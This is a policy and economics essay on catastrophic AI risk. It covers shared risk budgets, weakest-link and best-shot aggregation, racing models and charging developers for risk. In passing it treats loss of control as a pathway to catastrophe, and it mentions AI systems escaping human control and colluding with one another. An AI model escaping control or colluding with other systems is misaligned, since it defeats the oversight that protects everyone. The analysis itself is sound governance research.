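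The harder problem is measuring how much of a catastrophic AI risk budget a developer has used. There is no agreed way to tell whether it is 0.1% or 1%. Use of a carbon budget is easier to measure because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, and an inspector can work out a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns. A carbon budget also represents something physical, since warming rises roughly in line with all the carbon dioxide emitted so far.

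Koessler and colleagues call current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. Assessors have few past incidents to learn from and understand little about why AI systems fail. The information they need is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. A limit on risk also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Experience could not settle a dispute over those estimates, since a developer that stuck to a 0.2% annual share would cause a catastrophe about once in 500 years.

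Even harms that happen every day are hard to total. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts its analysis of cyber risk from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. With a tenfold range, a regulator could not tell whether a developer had kept to its share of the risk budget or used several times as much.

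A regulator could instead ration something it can count. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes permits for the computing operations that companies use to run their models, modeled on European emission permits. The permits would be free, so that companies had no reason to move abroad to avoid the cost. Some companies would get more than others, because equal allocations would probably force the largest to turn users away. The proposal therefore includes a way to divide the total, which any shared risk budget would need. But its goal is efficiency, and operations are a bad measure of danger. A harmless chatbot with a billion users could use far more permits than a small laboratory running a dangerous model.

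Rules on training compute have a similar weakness. Koessler and colleagues recommend using training compute only as a first filter for models that need a closer look, because it is easy to measure but a very imperfect proxy for risk. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a global ban on AI systems that use more than 10²⁴ operations, roughly the size of ChatGPT at the time. That cap applies to each system separately. Any number of developers could train models just below it, so it would not limit the total.

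### What existing proposals limit, and for whom

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "budget". It defines risk tolerance as the total level of risk society is willing to accept from AI systems, and says developers may "spend" risk up to that level. For example, a developer might give a large part of its budget to coding ability, which brings a risk of cyberattacks. It would then choose a test score that signals danger and the safeguards required once a model reaches that score. If it cannot put those safeguards in place, it has to halt development.

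Campos and colleagues treat the risk tolerance as society's, but the budget they describe is for one developer, which divides it among its own models' capabilities. Their example of a tolerance is no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If five developers each treated that as their own limit and used all of it, the total chance would be 41%. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance, and ask developers to set and publish their own only because regulators have not done so. In the meantime, their framework has no step for adding the developers' budgets together.

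Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, formally define the risk budget but apply it to a single AI system, dividing it among the system's data, hardware and models. They concede that the risk from each component generally can't be observed directly, so they propose inferring it from the system's behaviour.

Koessler and colleagues focus on individual decisions, such as whether a company should release a model. They recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to help set capability limits, which are easier to test, and that neither release decisions nor capability limits follow automatically from a risk estimate. They also observe that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer of the ways things could go wrong, because it covers a smaller share of the overall risk. The same reasoning implies that each developer's limit should be stricter as the number of developers grows, but they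 do not draw that conclusion.

Their examples from other industries do not include a risk budget shared among companies either. US aviation rules allow no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, and nuclear regulators set limits per reactor-year. If airlines fly twice as many hours, the rules allow twice as many crashes. Societies can live with that because the rest of the world survives a crash and can learn from it. In spaceflight, US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast during a launch, and later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The combined limit is a shared budget, but it covers the hazards of a single launch, not the launches of different companies.

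The thresholds in Anterola and colleagues' paper are meant as minimum standards for all developers. Each company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model reached a threshold, and could choose a stricter threshold for itself. For cyber risk, the lowest standard applies when a model can complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network at a rate distinguishable from zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Such a standard prevents a company from gaining an advantage by adopting weaker thresholds, but it does not become stricter when more companies reach it.

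Anterola and colleagues could not set a number for biological weapons. They calculate risk by multiplying the number of attacks attempted each year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm a successful attack would do. Analysts of cyber risk can check all three against data. For sophisticated biological attacks, the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate for the whole process, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can estimate the chance of success at each stage, but there is no record of attacks to check their estimates against.

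Existing tests do not provide a reliable estimate of the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks. Models already score near the maximum on some questions about planning an attack, but those tests do not measure the practical obstacles to obtaining, preparing and delivering a biological agent. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that covered the whole process, still had room for models to improve and had been validated across companies, and found none that met all three conditions. If specialists cannot defend an estimate for one kind of misuse, it is hard to see how a regulator could divide a risk budget that also includes loss of control.

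California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These figures set how severe a harm must be to count, not how likely it may be, so they don't create a risk budget for developers to draw down. Anterola and colleagues also note that the law penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own safety framework, so every developer could comply while the total risk kept rising.

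AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the clearest numerical ceiling, an example rule that companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month. Independent assessors would judge each company, which the group considers the best arrangement in principle but hard to carry out competently. A company just under the limit would create a risk of about 11% over a year. Because the limit applies to each company separately, five such companies could together create a risk of about 45% without breaking the rule, if their risks were independent.

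A treaty proposal described in Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* comes closest to a shared ceiling on risk. Development would pause once national AI safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable. This resembles closing a fishery once the fleet reaches a total catch limit, with no quotas for individual boats. Alaska managed halibut this way until 1995, and by the end boats were racing to catch what they could in seasons of a few days. Developers who expected a pause could have a similar reason to hurry.

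None of these proposals divides a single ceiling among developers, and neither does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. According to Gan's paper on racing, the accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Dividing a ceiling would require agreement on what it should be and who should set it. The 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but what the thresholds should be remained unclear. The idea of a shared risk budget is coherent, and it helps show why limits on individual companies do not limit the total. Somebody could set such a budget, but none exists yet for developers to draw down.

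### Reputation, evaluators and maintainers

Developers do share other things that can be depleted, including their industry's reputation. In 2002, Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett described a "reputation commons", in which the public cannot easily tell the firms in an industry apart, so one firm's misconduct damages them all. *Banks' Reputation Commons* applies the idea to banking and calls an industry's reputation an intangible commons. American chemical firms had acted on a similar concern in 1989 by starting a programme called Responsible Care. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that they hoped to improve the industry's image by dealing with environmental and safety problems voluntarily.

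Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recounts how the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to a backlash against every nuclear operator in the United States. The operators realised that they were "hostages of each other" and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, expects AI developers to face the same problem, because one careless company could set back the whole industry.

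Trout calls the industry's reputation a public good, while King, Lenox and Barnett call it a commons. Both descriptions are partly right. One company can benefit from public trust without leaving less for its competitors, and all of them gain when one company improves the industry's standing. But a company that causes an accident by cutting corners saves money while using up trust that the others needed. Reputation is also more like a fish stock than a risk budget is, since companies can see it fall in opinion polls and lost sales and can slowly rebuild it.

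An industry can protect its reputation without reducing risk. The owner of the Three Mile Island plant sued the manufacturer, and the case began to reveal damaging facts about both companies. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended before more came out. AI developers could likewise protect their shared reputation by hiding near misses, which would make the risk harder to measure.

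Evaluators' time is subtractable. Suppose a public institute has 20 evaluators, and a thorough test of one model takes four of them a month. The institute can test five models a month. If a sixth arrives, it has to wait or all six get a shallower test. The institute can turn developers away, so its staff time becomes a common-pool resource only if it promises to test every model submitted. The 1% monthly limit, like any scheme that relies on independent assessors, would depend on this capacity.

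The people who fix software flaws have less control over demand for their time. Anyone can report a flaw in a public open-source project, and each report takes some of the maintainers' time away from the others, so their attention is a common-pool resource by both tests. Its depletion is also visible, as a growing backlog of unfixed flaws. AI makes such reports much easier to produce. Anterola and colleagues cite one system of AI agents that found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. AI can also enlarge the resource by helping to write fixes, but maintainers still have to check each fix before users install it.

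## How developers' separate efforts combine into overall safety

Low risk is a public good, but a government needs to know more than that to decide whose safety work to support. Suppose it can pay for one extra safety programme, at either the most careful developer in the country or the most careless. The better choice depends on the aggregation rule, which is how individual contributions combine into the overall level of the good. For some public goods the government should support the strongest contributor, for others the weakest, and for others the choice makes no difference.

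### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up, as they do in the game where ten players have €10 each. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described goods for which the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets, and others for which the largest does. In the table, xᵢ is what contributor i puts in and X is the amount of the good supplied.

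| Rule | Formula | Supply when three people contribute 2, 5 and 9 | If the smallest contributor adds 1 | If the largest contributor adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| **Minimum (weakest link)** | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Maximum (best shot)** | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions add up, whichever country makes them. Hirshleifer's example of the minimum, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dike along their own stretch of coast, and a rising sea floods the whole island over the lowest dike. Vaccine research is closer to the maximum, because once one laboratory has a good vaccine, a worse one from another laboratory adds little.

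For many goods, the amount supplied lies between the sum of the contributions and the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives a formula for these cases that ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, it gives the minimum. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, contributions of 2, 5 and 9 supply 6.75 units, and an extra unit from the smallest contributor adds four times as much as one from the largest.

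The economist Todd Sandler calls these weaker-link goods. With better-shot goods, the largest contribution counts most, but the others still add something. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) find that both kinds are common in cooperation between countries, and they include dike building among their examples. Hirshleifer's example may therefore be less extreme than it looks, since flooding over a low dike on a large island does most damage to the land nearest the dike.

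Sandler's threshold goods appear only once total contributions reach a certain level. For instance, vaccination can stop an epidemic only if enough people get vaccinated. Mengesha (2026) writes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that cooperation can collapse when nobody knows where the threshold lies, even among people who would all prefer to cooperate. AI developers are in a similar position because they disagree about how much risk is too much.

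### Barrett's five types

Barrett (2007) applied these ideas to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?*, a book about global public goods. His classification has five types.

| Type | What supply depends on | Example | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single best effort** | The best effort by one country or group | Diverting an asteroid | Not normally |
| **Weakest link** | The weakest individual effort | Eradicating a disease | Yes, unless countries only need to coordinate |
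| **Aggregate effort** | The total effort of all countries | Slowing climate change | Yes |
| **Mutual restraint** | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Yes |
| **Coordination** | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for oil tankers | No, but enough countries have to take part |

The first three types correspond to Hirshleifer's maximum, minimum and sum. Mutual restraint and coordination describe what countries do, not how their actions combine. Restraint in using nuclear weapons follows the minimum, because one strike ends their non-use however many other countries hold back, whereas restraint in burning coal follows the sum, because each country's reduction adds to the total. A writer who calls AI safety a matter of mutual restraint still has to say which aggregation rule applies.

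Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's work, describes a spectrum from goods that one country can supply to goods that need every country. Slowing climate change falls in the middle because it needs many countries, but not those like Monaco and Montenegro that emit too little to make a difference. The same reasoning applies to frontier AI. Most countries have no frontier developer and could ignore a rule on training without affecting the result, but even one exception among the few organisations that build such models could matter a great deal.

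### What self-interested contributors do

When overall safety is the sum of developers' efforts, self-interested developers free-ride on one another. Forcing one developer to do more can also lead another to do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard that binds only the specialist can make the product less safe than no standard would, probably because the creator can leave the required safety work to the specialist. In the same model, suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance, because each company can rely on the other's commitment.

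Countries sometimes cooperate despite the temptation to free-ride. Anomaly contrasts the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, although both dealt with aggregate-effort goods. The Montreal treaty imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out once enough others had joined, while Kyoto's limits covered only the 38 wealthiest countries. The chemicals that destroy ozone also had cheap substitutes, unlike fossil fuels. A frontier developer has no easy substitute for being ahead of its rivals, so slowing down probably resembles giving up fossil fuels more than replacing ozone-destroying chemicals.

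Free-riding isn't worthwhile under the minimum rule, because an islander who builds no dike gets flooded along with everyone else. Brooks quotes a textbook game in which each of two players gives up 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 only if both contribute.

| Your choice | Your payoff if the other player contributes | Your payoff if the other player does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 1 | −1 |
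| **Do not contribute** | 0 | 0 |

Each player does best by matching the other. If both contribute, neither gains by stopping, so the best outcome is stable, unlike in the public-good game. But the outcome where neither contributes is also stable, since anyone who contributes alone loses 1. There are more stable outcomes when players can choose finer levels of effort. If each unit of effort lowers a player's payoff by 1, and raising the minimum by a unit adds 2 to everyone's payoff, up to ten units, any common level from zero to ten is stable.

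The level of safety developers reach depends on what they expect of one another. In the two-player game, a player does better by contributing if the other is more than 50% likely to contribute. If five developers all had to contribute before anyone benefited, with the same cost and benefit, each would do better by contributing only if each of the other four was more than 84% likely to contribute, assuming they decided independently.

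Developers can lower their safeguards to match other developers', as well as raise them. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allow safeguards to be lowered if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. If the minimum rule held exactly, such a clause would do no harm, because safeguards above the lowest level would protect nobody. If risks add up, every developer that invokes the clause increases the total risk.

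Matching also works badly when one contributor values the good less than the others do. Suppose one islander wants a dike four metres high and the neighbour is willing to build only 1.5 metres. Both will build to 1.5 metres, since a higher dike on one side wouldn't stop water coming in from the other. If the neighbour won't build a dike at all, the first islander has no reason to build one either. In Hirshleifer's corrected diagram, the two contributors match each other only up to the most that the less willing one would contribute.

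Above that level, one party can gain only at the other's expense unless one compensates the other. Suppose raising both dikes by another metre costs each islander 4, and is worth 10 to the first and 2 to the neighbour. The first would gain 6 and the neighbour would lose 2. If the first pays the neighbour 3, both come out ahead, by 3 and 1. Similarly, a careful AI company might do better to pay for a careless rival's safety work than to add more of its own, though its shareholders would find that strange.

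Such a bargain requires the parties to know each other's costs. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg study a weakest-link good when each contributor knows only its own costs. Even contributors who start out alike can settle on any of several outcomes, and the best of these is still inefficient. AI companies have a particular reason to conceal their costs, which reveal something about how their models work.

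A legal minimum avoids some of these difficulties, and careful companies might welcome one. Trout argues that compulsory insurance could raise both developers' profits and public welfare if it prevented an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island.

Under the maximum rule, contributors wait for whoever is most able or has most to gain. Suppose a safety method costs 20 to develop. If it is worth 30 to one developer and 10 to each of the others, the first will probably pay for it and the others will use it free. If it is worth 30 to two of them, each may wait for the other to pay. If it is worth only 15 to each of five developers, nobody will develop it alone, even though it is worth 75 to the group, so they need a way to share the cost. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, therefore expected the most free-riding under the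 maximum rule and the least under the minimum rule, and found this in their experiments.

A country with enough at stake may supply safety for its own reasons. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers could do this by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. They add that uncoordinated action could intensify a race and offset some of the benefit.

### Matching rules to routes to catastrophe

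A catastrophe could come about in several ways, and developers' efforts combine differently in each, so no single rule covers AI safety as a whole.

| Pathway | What determines safety | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment research** | The best methods found, and how many developers apply them | Better shot for discovery, sum for adoption |
| **Security of model weights** | The worst-guarded copy of a dangerous model | Minimum |
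| **Release of dangerous capabilities** | The developer least willing to hold back | Minimum |
| **Loss of control inside a developer** | Every developer's own chance of failure | Sum of risks |
| **Racing** | How far the leading developers slow down | Mutual restraint, often close to the minimum |

In alignment research, one team's discovery can serve everyone. "Better shot" describes this research more accurately than "best shot", because nobody knows beforehand which approach will work. If five teams each have an independent 20% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, so backing only the strongest team would be a mistake. Adoption follows the sum rule, since each developer that applies a solution lowers the total risk further.

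Anyone who wants to steal a dangerous model needs only one copy of its weights. If several developers have equally capable models, a thief will choose the one with the worst security, and further spending by the best-guarded company doesn't make the theft harder. Protection against theft therefore depends on the least secure developer among those whose models are worth stealing. When one developer is far ahead, its security matters most, even if others guard their weaker models carelessly.

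Release works in much the same way. If four developers withhold a model that could help someone make a biological weapon and a fifth publishes the weights of an equally capable one, the first four are no longer keeping the capability from anyone. The developer most eager to release determines the level of harm. The others' restraint may still have delayed access to the capability, if the fifth took another year to catch up.

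With loss of control, a failure at any one developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Even the safest developer can fail, so every developer's risk counts towards the total, unlike in a weakest-link problem, where only the least safe developer matters. Adding up developers' risks can still miss dangers that arise between their systems. Systems that are safe individually can be unsafe together, for example if they collude. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers connecting the two fields on this point.

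Racing is different because safety depends on developers not doing certain things, such as training a stronger model before they can control it. If each company tries to keep up with its fastest rival, the least restrained company sets the pace for all of them. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* cautions that races aren't necessarily dangerous and may bring useful AI sooner. They become dangerous when a developer's interest in speed diverges from everyone's interest in safety. The papers on racing covered in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* largely agree that competition undermines precautions. They disagree mainly about whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

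### Two earlier assignments compared

An essay from the research group AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's types to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, and assumed that governments would lead its development. It classed the technical problems of controlling such a system and giving it the right values, taken in isolation, as a single best effort, like asteroid defence. It classed preventing any country from keeping the benefits for itself as mutual restraint. The essay warned that a race would undermine both, because countries that feared a rival's victory would put speed ahead of safety.

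Nine years later, Blomquist and colleagues use three of Barrett's types. They treat developing standards for assessing safety as an aggregate effort. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are weakest-link efforts, needed wherever people develop or deploy AI, because unsafe work in one place can endanger everyone. Breakthroughs are single-best-shot efforts. An example would be a breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as specified.

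AI Impacts and Blomquist et al. both treat technical discoveries as best-shot goods, but they disagree about whether one good effort is enough. AI Impacts expected that the first superintelligent system might give whoever controlled it unprecedented power to shape the world, in which case the care that slower projects took would hardly matter. Blomquist et al. expect risk to come from many places at once. This assumption fits present conditions better, because several companies are at or close behind the frontier.

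Even if the first system did determine the whole outcome, "single best effort" would be a doubtful description, because safety would depend on the project that finished first, which might not be the safest. If skipping precautions saves time, the winner will tend to be one of the less careful projects, and the level of safety will be nearer to the minimum across projects than the maximum. AI Impacts partly allowed for this by applying the label only where there was no race.

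Researchers also differ on standards. Barrett's table, which AI Impacts reproduces, lists technical standards under coordination, where enforcement is rarely a problem because countries gain by following the same standard as everyone else. Blomquist and colleagues compare safety standards to the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals, and worry about "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. Their view is more convincing, since a company can gain an advantage by ignoring an expensive safety standard. But if developers can move freely, the laxest country determines how much safety they have to provide. That makes this a weakest-link problem rather than an aggregate effort, as Blomquist and colleagues call it.

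Blomquist and colleagues leave mutual restraint out of their three pathways, although elsewhere they describe rival states in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by neglecting safety whatever the other does. The AI Impacts essay makes restraint central. It suggests that if every power understood the danger, a taboo could develop around superintelligence like the one on nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945, even when doing so would have brought a military advantage. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a nuclear explosion is almost impossible to hide, whereas outsiders can easily miss a dangerous training run in a data centre that also does ordinary work.

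### Four careful developers and a careless one

Loss of control shows why it helps to distinguish the rules for combining developers' efforts. Suppose four developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year and a fifth has a 5% chance. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.999⁴ × 0.95, or about 5.4%.

| Change | Total risk |
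|---|---|
| No change | 5.4% |
| All four careful developers halve their risk | 5.2% |
| All four careful developers shut down | 5.0% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 2.9% |

Halving the careless developer's risk does about thirteen times as much good as halving the risk of the other four combined. A regulator with a small staff should therefore assign nearly all of them to that developer, as it would if safety were a weakest-link good.

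If the five developers were equally risky, each would need a risk of about 1.1% to produce the same total. Halving any one developer's risk would lower the total to about 4.9%, so it wouldn't matter which one the regulator chose. Halving the risk of four of them would lower it to 3.3%. Independent risks therefore combine almost like a weakest link when developers differ greatly, and like a sum when they are alike.

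The resemblance to a weakest link can lead to wrong predictions about what developers will do. In the unequal case, a careful developer that cuts its risk by 0.05 percentage points lowers the total by almost 0.05 points, about as much as the same cut by the careless developer would. The careless developer matters more because it has far more risk to cut, and probably cheaper ways to cut it. Since every developer's precautions lower the total risk, developers have little of the islanders' incentive to match one another and, like other contributors to a sum, have an incentive to let others do the work.

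That changes only at very high levels of risk. If the careless developer had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same 0.05-point cut by a careful one would lower the total risk by just 0.005 points. The careful developer's precautions would then be nearly worthless, because the careless one would probably cause a catastrophe anyway.

A regulator also has to identify the careless developer. Estimates of catastrophic risk are too unreliable to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%, but a fiftyfold difference might be visible from cruder evidence, such as missing safeguards or a record of ignored warnings. Finding the worst developer may therefore be easier than dividing a risk budget among all five.

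### Defences that protect against everyone's failures

Some precautions work without the cooperation of the developer that creates the risk. A software patch blocks an attack whichever model helped to plan it, and a vaccine can also protect people from an engineered virus whichever model helped to design it. Suppose all the risk in the example comes from misuse and one shared defence stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Total risk falls from 5.4% to 2.7%, slightly lower than if the careless developer had halved its own risk.

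Creating a defence adds a best-shot element, because one capable organisation can do it for everyone and a second patch for the same flaw adds nothing. Efforts to put the defence to use combine differently. A private American charity paid for the research behind both main polio vaccines, but Anomaly classes polio eradication as a weakest-link good because it can succeed only if all countries take part.

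An organisation that installs a patch gets protection whatever its neighbours do. Brooks made a similar point against the story of Anarchia. If two people share a square island, one of them can build a dike around the whole of their own half, including the side facing the neighbour. This costs half as much again per metre of height as a dike along the coast alone, but it protects them even if the neighbour's dike is low. The weakest-link rule applies only if people cannot wall themselves off in this way.

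Hospitals and banks can often pay to protect themselves from cyberattacks, but nobody can do the same against an AI system that has escaped control and can act anywhere. Shared defences therefore help more against misuse than against loss of control.

Shared defences are a public good, so developers have little reason to pay for them. Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency scenarios, in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger a response and what they would then do. The authority running it could check the plans for gaps and conflicts. But filing a plan costs much less than maintaining the capacity to carry it out, so the registry's effectiveness would depend heavily on another part of the proposal, under which participants could forfeit a bond if they failed to act when their own triggers were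 met.

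## Catastrophic risk as a harm that one actor can impose on all

A developer that runs a 5% annual risk of catastrophe exposes billions of people to a danger they did not choose, in addition to failing to contribute to everyone's safety. That exposure is a reason to classify the risk as a shared bad rather than its absence as a public good, although the two classifications are equivalent in the simplest model.

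### The same game with the sign reversed

In the public-good game, player i has an endowment e, contributes gᵢ and receives m for every unit in the total G. Let hᵢ be the amount the player keeps, and H the amount that all N players keep between them. Then gᵢ = e − hᵢ and G = Ne − H, and the payoff becomes

payoff of player i = mNe + hᵢ − m × H

In a game that describes this kind of harm, each of N players starts with mNe and can gain up to e more through a harmful activity. Each unit of the activity earns 1 for the player who carries it out and costs every player m. With ten players, an e of €10 and an m of 0.2, everyone starts with €20 and can take up to €10 more, but each euro taken costs all ten players 20 cents each.

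| | Payoff as a public good | Payoff as a shared bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone contributes, or nobody does harm** | 0 + 20 = €20 | 20 + 0 − 0 = €20 |
| **One player keeps €10: that player** | 10 + 18 = €28 | 20 + 10 − 2 = €28 |
| **One player keeps €10: each of the others** | 0 + 18 = €18 | 20 + 0 − 2 = €18 |
| **Everyone keeps €10** | 10 + 0 = €10 | 20 + 10 − 20 = €10 |

Every payoff matches, so self-interested players would act the same way under either description, although people in experiments do not always do so.

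Describing safety as a public good matches describing risk as a shared bad only when contributing to safety and refraining from harm are the same act, and with AI they often differ. A baker who has never trained a model contributes nothing to AI safety and creates no risk. The baker is a free-rider if safety is treated as a public good, but a bystander if risk is treated as a shared bad. A laboratory that makes vaccines against engineered viruses contributes to safety without giving up any harmful activity.

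The two labels also imply different starting points. Calling safety a public good assumes a world without safety, where every precaution is an achievement, while calling risk a shared bad assumes a world without risk, where every dangerous step takes something from other people. The second label is more accurate for an AI system that escapes human control, because the danger doesn't exist until somebody builds the system. Both labels apply to engineered viruses, which were a danger before language models existed, because developers can add to the risk and somebody has to supply the defences.

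Treating catastrophic risk as a harm puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that its next model is safe enough. If safety is instead something society buys, the people who want a test or a delay have to show that it is worth the money. The burden matters mainly because nobody can measure the risk reliably. When nobody can tell whether it is 0.1% or 1%, whoever has to prove their case will often lose.

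### Charging for risk or paying for safety

A negative externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) apply the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, comparing them with a carmaker whose faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as drivers. Drivers can respond by buying a safer car next time, but pedestrians don't have that influence because they aren't the carmaker's customers. Companies therefore tend to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders.

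Suppose a developer would gain $20 billion by training a more powerful model, but training it has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs the world $10 trillion. The developer would bear 1% of that loss.

| | Developer | Whole world |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain from the step** | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| **Loss in a catastrophe** | $100 billion | $10 trillion |
| **Expected loss, at a 1% chance** | $1 billion | $100 billion |
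| **Expected result** | $19 billion gain | $80 billion loss |

The developer proceeds, as it would at any risk below 20%, but the step is worth taking for the world only if the risk is below 0.2%. The right-hand column leaves out benefits to customers, which could change the answer. If the model were worth another $90 billion to them, the step would be worth taking for the world even at a 1% risk.

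A regulator could correct the developer's incentive by charging for risk or by paying for its removal. Suppose the developer could cut the risk from 1% to 0.1% by spending $15 billion on safety, and the regulator sets a price of $10 billion for each 0.1 percentage point. The safety work would then either save the developer $90 billion in charges or earn it $90 billion in payments. Both policies make the work worthwhile, as the equivalence of the two games would suggest.

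The charge and the payment differ in whether the developer goes ahead with the plan. Under the charge, it would have to spend $15 billion on safety and pay $10 billion for the remaining risk, which is more than the $20 billion it stands to gain, so it gives up the plan. Under the payment, it comes out $95 billion ahead and proceeds. Giving up is better for the world, because even the safer version costs more in safety work and expected harm than it brings in. Payments might also attract new developers, including some who draw up dangerous plans in order to be paid for making them safer.

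That is a strong argument for treating developers as sources of a shared bad. Payments suit people who reduce the risk without creating any, such as vaccine makers and the maintainers of open-source software, because a regulator has nothing to charge them for.

### Races in which the developer would perish too

A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developer's staff and shareholders, so 1% may seem far too low an estimate of its share of the loss. By the same calculation, the developer would not proceed if it valued its own loss at more than $2 trillion. But it might still proceed if it had a rival.

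*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

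Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the lower safety makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost balance when

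s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. The table uses the model's formulas with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| **2** | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| **5** | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| **5** | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk here. Knowing rivals' capabilities raises it too, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. In a third version of the model, each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams can then lower the risk if capability matters much more than haste, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that skipped precautions.

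The danger depends on precautions slowing teams down and on a rival's success being a real loss. With no enmity, the teams take every precaution, however many teams there are. Askell and colleagues point out that being first may not be much of an advantage, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn about the market from its experience. They add that an AI race may have no finish line, only a lead that companies keep trying to hold.

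Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a bleaker conclusion, that making the catastrophe worse does nothing to slow the race. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, which could do any intellectual work that humans can. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, with probability π, wins a prize V. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. If the loser gets none of the prize, the payoffs are

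leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because waiting does not protect the follower from the leader's AI. It therefore cancels out when a player compares leading with following, so the player prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I.

Suppose the prize is 100, the cost is 10, the chance of success is 90% and a catastrophe would cost each player 1,000. The leader can expect 90 − 100 − 10 = −20, and the follower −100. Each player would rather lead, although both would be better off at zero if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from about 11 to 122. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the top of the range rises to about 233 and the bottom stays the same.

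Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that holds its fire there can expect to survive, so it has a stronger reason to wait if war would be more destructive.

The result depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If both players might wait, the size of the catastrophe matters again. In the example, a player who deploys gets −20, and a player who waits gets −100 if the rival deploys and zero if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore better if the rival is less than 20% likely to deploy. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, deploying gives −120 and waiting gives −200 if the rival deploys, so waiting is better if the rival is less than 60% likely to deploy. This threshold rises as the catastrophe gets worse.

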